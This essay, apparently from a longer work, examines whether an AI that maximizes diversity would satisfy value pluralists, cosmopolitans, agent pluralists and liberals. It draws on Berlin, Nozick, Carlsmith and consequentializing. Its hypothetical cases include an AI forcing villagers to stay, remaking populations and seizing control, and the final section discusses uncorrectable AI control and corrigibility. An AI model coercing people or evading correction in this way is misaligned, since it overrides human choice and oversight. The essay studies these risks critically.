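Suppose someone solves the measurement problems, so that the AI has a sensible list of kinds, ignores random patterns, makes nobody suffer for the sake of completeness, and fills the galaxy with thousands of ways of life that are all good to live. Pluralists might still reject it, depending on why they wanted variety. Value pluralists believe there are many goods, cosmopolitans expect to find worth in strange lives, agent pluralists want many independent individuals, and liberals want people to choose their own ways of life. One person can hold all four views, but a diversity maximizer satisfies some of them better than others.

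### Many goods

A value pluralist reasons as follows:

1. There are several basic goods, such as friendship, knowledge and beauty, and none of them is just a form of another or a means to it.
2. More of one basic good does not fully make up for the absence of another.
3. So the best futures contain many goods.

Isaiah Berlin is the best-known defender of this kind of view in political thought. The philosopher Michael Stocker supports the first premise by pointing to regret. Someone who takes £20 instead of £10 has nothing to regret. But someone who spends her only free evening with a sick friend may regret missing the last night of an opera, even if she is sure she chose well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), pluralism can explain this regret, because the option she gave up was different as well as less good. Not every inner conflict needs this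 explanation, since some come from ignorance or irrationality.

The diversity maximizer could give value pluralists every good on their list, but it would not share their view of value. Its utility function ultimately rewards only variety, so it would promote friendship only because a galaxy with friendship is more varied than one without.

Her case is still consistent with the formal reply, because she ranked the evening with her friend above the opera, and a utility function can have a separate term for each basic good. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who lists happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty as goods, and still thinks that we should bring about the best outcome overall. Pluralists have to explain how such different values compare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If some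 comparisons have no answer, as with the musical and mathematical cultures, one utility function won't be enough. But someone can believe in many goods and also believe that every comparison has an answer, so value pluralism alone does not refute the formal reply.

### Strange lives

The cosmopolitan starts from history. As Yudkowsky describes it, people have many times met strangers, found their ways repugnant or confusing, and learned later that the strangers had good things of their own. The argument goes:

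1. People often fail to see the value in ways of life very unlike their own.
2. So finding a way of life strange is poor evidence that it is worthless.
3. So a future full of minds unlike ours could be as valuable as a future full of people like us.

A diversity maximizer would at least not impose the tastes of twenty-first-century humans on the galaxy forever, an outcome Yudkowsky and Soares call dystopian in *If Anyone Builds It*. But their objection to that outcome gives no reason to value strangeness itself. A cosmopolitan doesn't value a life less because it is strange, whereas the maximizer would value it more. Soares's puppet shows are very strange, yet cosmopolitans see no value in them because nobody is there to appreciate them.

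A diversity maximizer that makes only worthwhile lives comes closer to what cosmopolitans want. But cosmopolitans expect to be wrong about which lives are worthwhile, and to find out by meeting strangers. If the maximizer has a fixed list of worthwhile lives, it won't correct that list in response to anything it meets.

### Many individuals

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if there were clearly many distinct individuals. There are already millions of running copies of models like GPT, so in one sense the condition is easy to meet. But he thinks it isn't obvious that a group of GPTs working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind. He doesn't spell out why individuals matter. One plausible argument is:

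1. It is good for beings to act on their own judgement, and not only for good things to happen to them.
2. A single mind has only one judgement to act on, and so does a set of copies that always agree.
3. So a good future contains many individuals who can disagree and act on their disagreements.

*In the Name of All That Needs Saving*, an essay about what a tolerant AI would do with the universe, supports the first premise with an example. Someone who wants a forest near their home would be happy if a god put one there, but if they also want to write some books, they would not be happy if the god wrote them. Plenty of what people want is, like writing the books, something they want to do themselves.

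A diversity maximizer could fill the galaxy with individuals who write their own books and shape their own surroundings. But it would still make the large decisions itself, and the inhabitants would have no say in which peoples exist, where they live, or how long their worlds last.

### Ways of life that people choose

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to experiment with different ways of living, and that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) ends with a "framework for utopia", in which people form whatever communities they like, leave them when they want to, and may not impose their own utopia on anyone else. A liberal of this sort can argue:

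1. Each person has a right to decide how to live, within limits that protect others.
2. The right does not depend on whether the decision makes the world more varied.
3. So nobody may impose a way of life on people for the sake of variety.

Liberals expect free people to live in many different ways, and usually welcome it, but they value the freedom more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some liberals, following Berlin, derive their politics from value pluralism, the claim that there are many basic values, but that liberalism doesn't need this claim.

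*In the Name of All That Needs Saving* describes a similar arrangement, which it calls a patchwork. In its example, three people share a flat, and two want the walls red while one wants them blue. The person who wants blue would get blue walls in the third of the flat where she spends most of her time, and the rest would be red. This would be better than painting everything purple, which would please none of them. In a galaxy, groups would get regions in proportion to their stake in it, and anyone could leave.

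The diversity maximizer would give liberals a long menu, but it would interfere if everyone ordered the same dish.

### A planet where everyone wants to be alike

On a hypothetical planet, ten million people wear identical grey coats, sing the same songs and hold the same beliefs. They moved there as adults because they like living this way, and any of them can leave.

If nobody else in the galaxy lives like this, the planet adds a way of life, and the diversity maximizer has a reason to protect it. That reason lasts only while the grey coats are rare. If the people of 99 other planets freely adopted them, a liberal would leave all hundred planets alone, but a maximizer that counts ways of life would need only one of them and could raise its score by remaking the other 99.

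Requiring variety within every planet would not make the planets differ from one another. If they all had to contain the same mixture of clothing and music, they would be alike. Anyone who wants variety between communities has to accept some uniformity within them.

The other pluralists would judge the grey planet by different criteria. A value pluralist might admire the sense of belonging but regret how little room there is for originality. A cosmopolitan would want to know how the inhabitants experience their life before judging it. An agent pluralist would ask why the inhabitants agree, and would see ten million individuals if each had thought about it, but something closer to one individual if a signal synchronizes their brains.

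The children are the hardest case for liberals, because they never chose to move there. Carlsmith notes that people disagree about how much of a child's life parents should control, although nobody may abuse a child even in private. A right to leave means little to someone who has never heard of anywhere else, so a liberal might insist that the children learn about other planets. The diversity maximizer could demand this too, for its own reasons, but it would drop the demand if too many of the children left.

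### A valley whose people want to leave

In the opposite case, the last 200 speakers of a language live in a mountain valley. All of them want to move to the city and raise their children in the city's language.

A diversity maximizer could start by offering the villagers money to stay, or a good school in the valley. Liberals don't object to offers that people are free to refuse. But if the villagers refuse, only force will keep their way of life going, and the maximizer will use force unless something else in its utility function outweighs the loss of that way of life. It might, for example, block the road so that the villagers can't leave.

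Value pluralists can agree with liberals that the villagers should go and still think, like the woman who missed the opera, that the right choice leaves something to regret. Recordings could preserve the songs and the grammar, but not the way of life. The case is harder if one old man wants to stay. He can't keep the language alive alone, but wanting company doesn't entitle him to make his neighbours stay.

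The maximizer could also let everyone leave and create 200 new people who speak the language and love the valley. This would coerce nobody, so a liberal could not name anyone whose wishes it had ignored. A value pluralist might be delighted, but an agent pluralist might be uneasy that the new villagers exist to preserve diversity and that the maximizer chose what they would love. Parents also shape what their children love, though, and some have had children to keep a farm going. A better test is what the maximizer would do if the new villagers' children wanted to move to the city.

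### Promoting variety and respecting people

*Promoting* diversity means bringing about more of it, while *respecting* people who differ from you means treating their wishes and boundaries as limits on what you may do to them. Someone who promotes diversity has a reason to fill an empty planet with a new kind of people and to change one of two identical villages. Respect alone gives no reason to fill the planet and a good reason to leave both villages alone.

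Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* is about respect ("Clippy" means the paperclip maximizer). He thinks being nice involves giving some weight to other agents' preferences just because they have them, and he points out that paperclip maximizers aren't the only agents that fail to do this. A utilitarian with enough power would in theory have a reason to take human bodies apart and use the matter to produce pleasure more efficiently. The same goes for any agent that cares only about achieving its favourite arrangement of matter, because existing people are unlikely to be part of it. A diversity maximizer would favour a varied arrangement, but the people alive now are very unlikely to be the most varied population their atoms could make.

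Carlsmith calls a preference about what others do within their own sphere a *meddling preference*. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and keep them in their own garages. Their neighbours collect stamps or watch bad television. A liberal would leave them all alone. But a ranking of whole worlds covers what everyone does in their own garage, so most such rankings include meddling preferences. A diversity maximizer would meddle in an unusual way, since it would welcome the first paperclip lover but value each additional one less.

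To test his own attitude to succession, Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and they are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He thinks we should stop them with a computer virus if we could, and bets that even Page would agree, because the basic rights to life, liberty and property come before any question about who is superior. If the fleet carried a hundred species that would all settle on Earth, we should have the same right to defend ourselves. But an agent that tried to maximize the number of species would exchange one species for a hundred, so an agent like that in control of the virus might not use it.

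### One designer or many

Two hypothetical galaxies contain the same thousand ways of life. An AI designed the first and keeps its peoples in balance. In the second, the inhabitants produced the variety themselves by arguing, moving house, copying their neighbours and making mistakes. A diversity measure that depends only on a galaxy's contents gives both the same score. But if a tenth of the people in each galaxy changed their minds about how to live, the second galaxy would change, while the first would change only if the AI allowed it.

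Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, remarks that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and these are technical, not political. The designed galaxy has one settled end, which is variety. Its inhabitants could disagree about everything, but the AI would use their disagreements to serve that end, and no vote could change it.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want a tightly controlled future either. They hope that humanity will start new civilizations with care and eventually step back and let them develop on their own. A diversity maximizer might also step back for a while, because free people could invent ways of life that no designer would have thought of. But if their choices began to converge, it would no longer have a reason to leave them free, and it would take back control just when people most agreed about how they wanted to live.

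### How much to tolerate

Respect for other people's values has limits that are hard to state. Someone who embraced every value equally would seem to have no preferences left. If Ann wants a hill covered with trees and Bo wants it bare, someone who embraces both aims equally has no reason to plant trees or cut them down. If Cy wants everybody else dead, nobody can embrace both his aim and everyone else's.

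A tolerant agent can avoid the first problem by separating whose wishes count from what it likes. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* gives the examples of a crystal on a desk and a very annoying person. Someone may love the crystal, but it has no wishes to take into account. The annoying person should have a say even though nobody wants him around. An agent that makes this distinction can have strong views about its own share of the galaxy and still let others run theirs.

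Cy needs a different answer. Carlsmith rejects the extreme view that we should do nothing except satisfy everyone's preferences, partly because it would make a sadist's wish to torture a reason in favour of torture. The limits he sets concern what people do to one another, so he would let peaceful AIs make paperclips in their backyards but would not let anyone keep suffering slaves there.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe "something like a cosmic paradox of tolerance", in which people who want a diverse future can't hand it to a mind that would dominate the universe and make it uniform. The phrase recalls Karl Popper's warning that unlimited tolerance for the intolerant may end tolerance altogether. Yudkowsky and Soares would still allow minds that care nothing for variety to exist one day, as long as none had absolute power. A diversity maximizer only partly fits their description, because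 it would dominate the universe without making it uniform.

Forbidding conquest may not be enough to keep power spread out. Carlsmith imagines that his paperclip lovers are unusually productive and gradually become the dominant group, even though every deal they make is fair. If they start with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent, they will own half of all wealth after about 160 years and 99 per cent after about 320.

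Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste even if it happened this way, but he considers it very different from killing people for their atoms and closer to losing a race to settle empty land. He concludes that liberal rules might not be enough for a good future, and that people who care about love, joy and beauty also need enough power to sustain these things. A diversity maximizer would do better here than strict liberals, since it would stop the paperclip lovers long before they owned everything. Less strict liberals could tax them, though Carlsmith says he has no settled account of when that would be fair.

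### Writing respect into the utility function

A defender of the formal reply can answer all of this by adding whatever pluralists want to the utility function, such as people shaping their own lives. The function could even give the highest value to futures in which the AI protects people from conquest and otherwise leaves them alone. Carlsmith allows that someone could rank worlds by how well people respect one another's boundaries, though he finds such rankings rare in practice.

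Moral philosophers call the general version of this move *consequentializing*. Consequentialists believe that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. On many other theories, certain acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) describes how to turn the second kind of theory into the first by treating whatever is relevant to whether an act is right as relevant to how outcomes rank. For example, if breaking promises is wrong, then a broken promise counts as making an outcome worse. Portmore argues that this works for every plausible theory.

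To satisfy the liberal, we could subtract 1,000 from the diversity score for each person remade by force. Remaking the 99 grey planets would add at most 99 kinds, so the AI would not remake even one inhabitant against her will.

But suppose two other AIs are each about to remake a village by force, and our AI can stop them only by forcibly remaking a third village of the same size. Its utility function counts one forcibly remade village as half as bad as two, so it goes ahead. Nozick called this way of handling rights a "utilitarianism of rights", and objected that rights are limits on what each of us may do, not a quantity to maximize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* has an everyday example. Most people think Abe should not break his promise, other things being equal, even if breaking it would prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs.

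The usual repair is to let the ranking depend on who is acting. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he ranks the world where he keeps his promise and the others break theirs above the world where only he breaks his. A bystander has no reason to rank them that way. The philosopher Hammerton calls rankings of this kind position-relative. Similarly, our AI's utility function could subtract points only for the AI's own uses of force. The AI would then leave the third village alone and still have a single utility function.

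An absolute limit raises a further difficulty. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* explains that an absolute rule against lying becomes, roughly, an infinite penalty on one's own lies. An infinite penalty breaks the continuity axiom, as putting diversity first did. But with a finite penalty of 1,000, the AI will remake someone by force if that adds 1,001 kinds. Most liberals could probably accept a large enough finite penalty, since few of them think force can never be justified.

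### What a shared ranking cannot express

Brown asks when a moral theory's verdicts could come from one complete ranking of worlds that everyone shares. He proves that, for choices between finitely many worlds, this is possible exactly when the theory meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** which of the available worlds someone may choose doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one of the available worlds is always permissible.
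- **Dominance:** if world x is permissible and world y is not in some choice that includes both, then y is never permissible when x is available.

Rights that limit each agent's own actions violate agent neutrality. Suppose that only one AI, P, uses force in one world, and only another AI, Q, uses force in a second world. P must choose the second world and Q must choose the first, so they cannot be following the same ranking. Brown compares them to two runners who both want to win. Their goals can be described in the same words, but success for one is failure for the other. He concludes that such theories give each of us a different thing to maximize. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, also thinks that whether a theory is agent-neutral matters more than whether it is consequentialist.

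Brown's result limits the formal reply, but it does not refute the claim that one AI can respect people and have one utility function. If ten civilizations each refuse to use force themselves, each may have a utility function, but the ten functions differ. We can describe their whole society as pursuing a single goal only by the kind of free redescription that fits a function to any behaviour.

Dominance can cause trouble even for a single agent. Brown's example is a rule that permits any option at least 80 per cent as good as the best one. If the available worlds are worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the rule permits the world worth 100 but not the one worth 80. If the worlds are worth 100, 80 and 60, the cut-off is 80, and the rule permits both. No single ranking fits both results, because the first requires the world worth 100 to rank above the one worth 80, and the second requires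 them to tie.

Pluralists might well want a successor that followed such a rule, because it could stop early, taking most of what was available and leaving the rest for others. The formalist can correctly say that an AI that always chose the best option would never break the rule, but such an AI would never stop early.

Some critics say consequentializing gets moral explanations backwards. W. D. Ross argued that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong, so the badness can't explain the wrongness. More recently, Christopher Howard has objected that someone who refuses to kill one person to save five should be thinking of the victim, not of avoiding wrongdoing herself. Defenders answer that respect for the victim can be the reason she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't kill him. People living under an AI would probably care more about whether it left them alone than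 about who was right in this debate.

Moral theories are easy to redescribe in one another's terms, which should worry the formalist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that we can redescribe utilitarianism as a theory about respect by stipulating that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximizes happiness. Knowing that an AI successor has a utility function therefore doesn't tell us whether it is liberal or despotic.

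### Who has control, and what if the function is wrong?

Even an AI that is trying to be fair must decide whose wishes count. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* considers a universe with two humans, Alice and Bob, and two chickens. Alice and Bob would each spend 40 per cent of any resources on their own existence, 40 per cent on the other's, 10 per cent on their house and 10 per cent on the chickens. The chickens would spend everything on themselves. But Alice thinks a human's wishes count ten times as much as a chicken's, while Bob thinks they count equally. Alice or Bob then gains control of the universe, hands out shares according to their own view, and lets everyone spend their share as they like.

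| Final share of resources | If Alice is in control | If Bob is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Each human | 36% | 20% |
| Each chicken | 9% | 27.5% |
| The house | 9% | 5% |

Under Bob, the chickens end up with more than the humans because the chickens give nothing away. Neither Alice nor Bob is selfish, and both include respect for others in their goals, but Alice would be horrified by Bob's universe. Carlsmith raises a similar question about AIs. He thinks that if programmers who could decide the future alone ought to give all of humanity a say, they would need a good reason to leave out the AIs that already share the world with us. Leaving out those with different values, he argues, would exclude many humans too.

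As a sensible precaution, the formalist can add a term to the utility function that rewards the AI for accepting correction. But if that term is wrong and the AI already controls everything, nobody else will be able to fix it.

Spreading control among many agents limits the damage one mistake can do. Suppose each AI's utility function has a 10 per cent chance of being so wrong that everything the AI controls becomes worthless. If one AI controls the galaxy, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing all of it. If a hundred AIs control a hundredth each and their mistakes are independent, the expected loss is still 10 per cent, but the chance of losing more than a quarter of the galaxy is below one in 100,000. Someone whose utility is the square root of the fraction of the galaxy that survives would prefer the hundred AIs, because their expected utility would be about 0.95 instead of 0.90.

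The calculation assumes that the AIs' mistakes are independent and that each AI keeps to its own hundredth. A hundred copies of one AI would all make the same mistakes, so Alexander's question about nations and hive minds matters in practice. With a hundred separate utility functions, at least one is almost certainly badly wrong, and the other AIs would have to be strong enough, and cooperate well enough, to stop the AI with that function from taking their shares.
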